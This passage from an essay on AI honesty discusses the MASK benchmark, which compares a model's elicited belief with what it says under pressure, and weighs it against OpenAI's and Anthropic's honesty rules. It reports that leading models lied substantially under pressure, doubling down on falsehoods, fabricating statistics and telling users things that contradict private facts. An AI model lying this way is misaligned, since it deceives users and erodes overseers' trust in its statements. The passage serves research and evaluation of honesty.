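A rule about what a system takes to be true helps only if the system says what it takes to be true. Most tests of truthfulness can't measure whether it does, because a wrong answer may come from ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore elicits the model's belief separately, then puts the model in a situation that pushes it toward a false statement, and compares the two answers. A model that gets a fact right at first and then denies it has lied, whereas a model that gets the fact wrong both times is inaccurate but honest.

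Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most of the leading models of early 2025 did well on ordinary truthfulness tests but still lied substantially under pressure. In the rule's terms, larger models had a better *T* but were no more likely to choose from it. So training a model on more facts will not make it follow the rule.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, across more than 1,500 examples. Some test whether a model doubles down on a falsehood it has already told. Others prompt it to fabricate statistics or continue a draft that already contains false claims. In one kind, the instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different.

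That last kind shows how much a score depends on whose rule one applies. If a business explicitly orders the false story, the order overrides OpenAI's default and the model may tell it, as Fred does. Anthropic forbids it whenever the story could deceive the user. Continuing somebody else's draft needn't be a lie under either company's rule, if the person who asked knows that the model isn't speaking for itself. So a model could follow its own company's document exactly and still get a poor honesty score. That doesn't excuse the results, since doubling down on a lie breaks both companies' rules, but it makes the overall score hard to read as a measure of how often models break those rules.

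Ren and colleagues report that simple methods, including some that adjust a model's internal representations, made models more honest. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. It reported broad improvement from one model to the next, but conceded that a small part of this came from grading older models by newer rules. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

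None of these methods of comparing statements with beliefs would catch the hopeful reply to the sick man, because telling him that some people live for decades is consistent with the model's belief that his chance is 30 percent. To catch it, developers would have to show the reply to readers, ask them what chance they now think he has, and score their estimates by the squared distance from 0.3. With the example's figures, the hopeful statement would get a penalty of about 0.12, the gloomy one 0.06 and the plain one zero.
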